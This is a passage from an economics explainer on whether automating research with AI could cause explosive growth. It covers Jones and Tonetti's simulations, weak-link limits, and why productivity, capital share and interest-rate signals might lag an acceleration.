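where $Q$ is the stock of useful ideas, $\dot Q$ is the number of new ideas each year, $R$ is research effort and $\bar q$ is a constant. If $\lambda$ is below one, doubling research effort yields less than twice as many ideas, for example because researchers duplicate each other's work. If $\phi$ is positive, old ideas make new ones easier to find. If it is negative, discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out.

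Jones and Tonetti set $\lambda$ at 1 and $\phi$ at −2, based on earlier research into whether ideas are getting harder to find. The stock of ideas then grows at a rate proportional to $R/Q^3$, so once the stock has doubled, keeping the same growth rate takes eight times as much research. Research effort has to grow by 3% a year for ideas to keep growing by 1% a year.

AI changes this if better ideas add to research effort. Suppose that a 1% larger stock of ideas raises research effort by $\beta$%. Then $\dot Q$ is proportional to $Q^{\lambda\beta+\phi}$, and growth explodes if

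$$\frac{\lambda\beta}{1-\phi} > 1$$

With $\lambda$ at 1 and $\phi$ at −2, $\beta$ has to be above 3 for the stock of ideas, in theory, to become infinite on a finite date. Below 3, discoveries get harder faster than research effort grows, and the growth of ideas slows down unless something else adds to research.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones consider an economy in which machines do all the research and extra output is used to build more of them. Research effort then rises roughly in line with ideas, so $\beta$ is about one, and growth explodes if $\phi$ is above zero. The evidence suggests that $\phi$ is below zero on average. One reason is that human researchers have more and more to learn before they can contribute, which might not slow down an AI. Another is that the easiest discoveries come first, which Aghion and colleagues compare to fishing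 out a pond. A more capable researcher could not replenish those easy discoveries.

AI software might be easier to improve than technology in general. If better algorithms let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, $\beta$ is again one, and growth explodes if $\lambda/(1-\phi)$ is above one. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains how the conventional model derives this ratio from past growth rates. For example, if the quality of algorithms grew by 30% a year while research inputs grew by 20%, the ratio would be 1.5. Epoch AI doubts that this calculation is complete, because some research steps have to wait for others.

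Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, makes a related objection about how long each loop takes. If AI's ability doubles in 12 months, then in 6, then in 3, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. But they cannot all fit if training and testing a new model always takes at least a month. Ord shows that ability can become infinite on a finite date only if the time per loop quickly approaches zero, although growth can still be faster than exponential if it does not.

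### How much automation an explosion would take

Those equations treat all research as one activity. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model several research sectors that help each other. Better chips help researchers who work on algorithms, and better algorithms help chip designers. The model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research and computing.

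Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculate in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column on the same work, that growth would explode if AI did 13% of the tasks in every sector. If it did 8%, the long-run growth rate would double. A hardware research task counts for about ten times as much as a task in final goods production, because returns to research have diminished much more slowly in hardware than elsewhere. In one simulation where AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, output becomes infinite within six years.

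These thresholds are low because the calculation sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at one, which removes weak links. Most estimates of that elasticity are below one. Davidson and colleagues agree that weak links matter, and show that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. The 13% and six-year figures do not include that requirement. They also point out that the explosion may take many decades if the feedback is only slightly stronger than the threshold.

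Even where a growth explosion is technically possible, someone has to pay for the research. Aghion and colleagues consider inventions that machines start and people finish. If AI makes the machine step nearly instant, each invention becomes obsolete almost as soon as it appears, so firms stop paying for the human step and growth tapers off.

### Two simulations

Jones and Tonetti combine automated research with weak links. In their model, firms spend a fixed share of output on research, which produces the ideas that lead to automation. They simulate one future in which machines keep improving as they have in American private business since 1950, and one in which all machines improve as quickly as those in the computer industry.

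| | AI continues past patterns | The whole economy behaves like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than workers | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Share of remaining human tasks automated each year, at first | 1.7% | 4% |
| Growth of income per person, at first | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Strength of the feedback, where growth explodes above 1 | 0.95 | 2.06 |
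| Outcome if machines come ever closer to doing every task | Growth approaches 19% a year, extremely slowly | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |

The strength of the feedback is $\lambda\beta/(1-\phi)$ from the explosion condition. When it is below one, long-run growth of income per person is

$$g = \frac{\Phi\,n}{1-\Phi}$$

where $\Phi$ is the strength of the feedback and $n$ is population growth, which Jones and Tonetti set at 1% a year. Long-run growth is 2% a year when $\Phi$ is 0.67, 4% when it is 0.8, 9% when it is 0.9 and 19% when it is 0.95. The economy can therefore get most of the way to the threshold while its long-run growth rate stays within the historical range.

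If AI continues past patterns, income per person in 2060 would be only 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2% a year. No test could detect such an acceleration early, because growth varies too much from year to year. If growth in a typical year is two percentage points away from its trend, chance alone moves a ten-year average by about 0.6 points, which is more than the total increase in the growth rate by 2075.

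The computer case should be much easier to detect. American labour productivity grew by 2.2% in 2025, about half as fast as income per person grows at the start of that case's simulation, so the economy does not appear to be on this path yet, though it could join it later. An explosion would still take decades, about 40 years from the start in the full simulation and about 23 in a rough one-equation approximation that Jones and Tonetti also give.

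Capital's share of income has three possible futures in each simulation:

- If machines eventually do every task, it rises to 100% and growth explodes.
- If people always have to do 3% of tasks, it falls to zero and growth slows to 0.5% a year, the rate at which workers improve.
- If machines come ever closer to doing every task but never quite get there, it stays at about 36%, even in the computer case, where growth explodes.

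When AI continues past patterns, growth follows almost the same path for 75 years in all three futures.

### Why the statistics could stay flat

Capital's share can stay flat during an acceleration if better machines and further automation keep offsetting each other. Output per worker then grows at the rate

$$b + \frac{x}{1-\sigma}$$

where $x$ is the share of remaining human tasks that firms automate each year, and $b$ covers improvements in workers and everything else. With $\sigma$ between tasks at 0.3, raising $x$ from 1.7% to 4% adds 3.3 percentage points to annual growth without changing capital's share. In one of Aghion and colleagues' simulations, the share stays constant for 150 years while growth keeps rising. In another, automation comes in bursts of thirty years, and at one point a high capital share coincides with slow growth. Trammell and Korinek similarly write that AI may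 end the long stability of growth, of labour's share, or of both.

Productivity could stay flat for longer if AI first speeds up research. National accounts value most of the research that firms do for themselves at cost. If an AI developer spends $10 billion on research and its AI systems make that research twice as productive, statisticians still record $10 billion of investment. The gain enters the figures only when someone uses the results to produce something else.

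That step may be slow, because much of what an economy produces is physical. Aghion and colleagues imagine an AI whose ability at cognitive tasks becomes infinite. As long as production also needs physical tasks, output stays finite and may hardly change. Computers became about 100 billion times faster after the Second World War, but power plants became only modestly more efficient, and the laws of thermodynamics limit further gains. Output would grow rapidly only if the AI also improved physical technology quickly.

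An explosion in growth would also leave little time to notice it. In the simplest equation that produces one, the growth rate doubles whenever the time left until the explosion halves. If an economy growing by 2% a year were six years from an explosion, its growth rate would be 2.4% after one year, 3% after two, 4% after three, 6% after four and 12% after five. For the first two years, the figures would look much like those of the late 1990s.

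Capital goods prices might not give an earlier warning either, since official indexes mostly leave out AI services.

### Disagreement about the pace of automation

Critics of Jones and Tonetti mostly accept that weak links limit growth but expect people to stop being the weak link much sooner. The blogger behind Bayesian Investor, which covers AI and markets, expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in a newer version of Jones and Tonetti's computer case. The difference comes mainly from when robots arrive. The blogger expects machines that can do general physical work as well as a typical person by about 2030, and reads the slower simulation as putting them in the 2040s or later.

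On this view, estimates of how strongly human tasks limit output stop mattering once machines do those tasks. Energy and other physical limits would become the new weak links. Jones and Tonetti's historical data also end between 2017 and 2023, too early to reflect AI systems that can learn many kinds of task. The blog relies instead on data from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems that measures the length of task AI can complete. METR reported in November 2026 that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. But METR tests largely software tasks, so its results provide little direct evidence about robots.

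Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects to the model's structure. The model has a single stock of ideas that improves machines at every task, so it cannot represent AI research that mainly improves AI, or inventors who concentrate on the tasks that hold output back. It also assumes that $\lambda$ and $\phi$ stay constant, although AI might change them by helping scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments. Coey suggests adding tasks that people and machines do together, and "digital workers" that firms could accumulate through investment.

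Some of these objections are stronger than others. Inventors have always had reasons to work on bottlenecks, so the historical pace of automation already reflects some of that effort. Machines in the model can already replace workers completely within a task, so digital workers would change the forecast only if they were good at tasks that other machines do badly. Leaving out the feedback loop between AI and AI research is more serious, because that loop is the main reason to expect a break with the past. Coey concedes that such extensions are much easier to propose than to build.

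Jones and Tonetti argue that change will be slow because machines have to take over nearly all the weak links before growth can take off. Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than twenty years after a driverless vehicle race in 2005. He and Tonetti think people will keep some tasks for decades, such as comforting a patient with dementia at night and rewiring an old building.

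Conversable Economist reports Jones's calculation that replacing all cognitive labour, if it made up half of the economy's inputs, would raise GDP by only 19%. That result requires an elasticity of substitution of about 0.2; at 0.5, the same formula gives a doubling of GDP. The calculation also assumes that the physical half of the economy stays unchanged, which the critics dispute. The argument therefore depends mostly on when machines can do physical work cheaply, and data on past automation cannot settle that.

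### Signs that could come earlier

Financial markets might respond before output does. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* that people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so lenders would demand higher interest rates. People who expect AI to kill them would also save less, so high rates could be a sign of either belief. The standard formula is

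$$r = \rho + \eta\,g$$

where $r$ is the real interest rate, $g$ is expected growth, $\rho$ is people's impatience, including any fear of an early death, and $\eta$ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as they get richer.

Suppose that $\eta$ is one and everyone is certain that growth will rise from 2% to 10% a year in ten years. A bond that matures before then would not react, but the yearly return on a thirty-year bond would rise by about 5.3 percentage points. If investors thought the acceleration had only a 20% chance, the return would rise by about 0.6 points, because the bond would be worth most to them if the acceleration never came, and that possibility would dominate its price.

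Real interest rates are therefore a good test of whether markets are confident of an acceleration, but not of whether they think one is possible. Rates also rise when governments or data centre builders borrow more. The mild rise in real rates that the Stanford tracker recorded in mid-2026 could easily have come from data centre construction. Investors may also be wrong about whether an acceleration is coming.

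Measurements inside AI companies are closer to the start of the causal chain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimates that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. This is direct evidence that the feedback loop has begun, and it appeared while national productivity growth was not rising.

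A single doubling in the pace of research doesn't show that the loop is strong enough for an explosion, because it could be a one-time gain, like the faster productivity growth of 1995–2004. To tell the difference, evaluators would need to see whether the pace keeps rising, and how much faster it rises than spending on researchers and computing. Outsiders also cannot check much of the case, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Progress on well-specified tasks may also be faster than progress on research problems that nobody has defined yet.

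Faster progress in chip design would be an important intermediate sign, because hardware research has a large weight in Davidson and colleagues' model. A wave of useful inventions outside computing would be even stronger evidence that national productivity growth was about to speed up.

### How much the missing signs prove

The weight of missing co-movement depends on how likely the three series would be to stay apart if an acceleration were under way. Bayes' rule turns this into numbers:

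$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{no co-movement if growth is accelerating})}{P(\text{no co-movement if it is not})}$$

In the table, an economist starts with a 20% probability that an acceleration is under way and a 95% probability that co-movement would be absent if there were no acceleration. The other probabilities are illustrative, but their order follows from the models.

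| Kind of acceleration | Chance of no co-movement if it is under way | Economist's belief after seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap machines easily replace workers, and output has been accelerating for decades | 10% | 3% |
| Machines take over more and more tasks, but weak links still limit output | 60% | 14% |
| AI speeds up AI research but has not yet changed the wider economy | 90% | 19% |

The absence of these signs is strong evidence against Nordhaus's own mechanism once it has had time to work, because a capital share that rose steadily for a few decades should be obvious in national statistics. Their absence is also strong evidence against any claim that growth has already reached, say, 10% a year. Such a claim is about output itself, so the productivity figures are enough to test it, and capital's share and capital goods prices add little.

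If weak links still limit output, the evidence is weaker and comes almost entirely from productivity. Ten or twenty years without faster growth would count against a rapid acceleration of this kind, such as Jones and Tonetti's computer case, but a flat capital share would not. Growth in that case can explode without all three signs appearing, so it would not help to wait for them all.

If the series on Nordhaus's list do not move together, that is hardly evidence against an acceleration still confined to research, or against dangers that do not depend on output. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its risks forward, because damaging a single link can do great harm. Someone could use an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory while every series on the list still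 looked normal.
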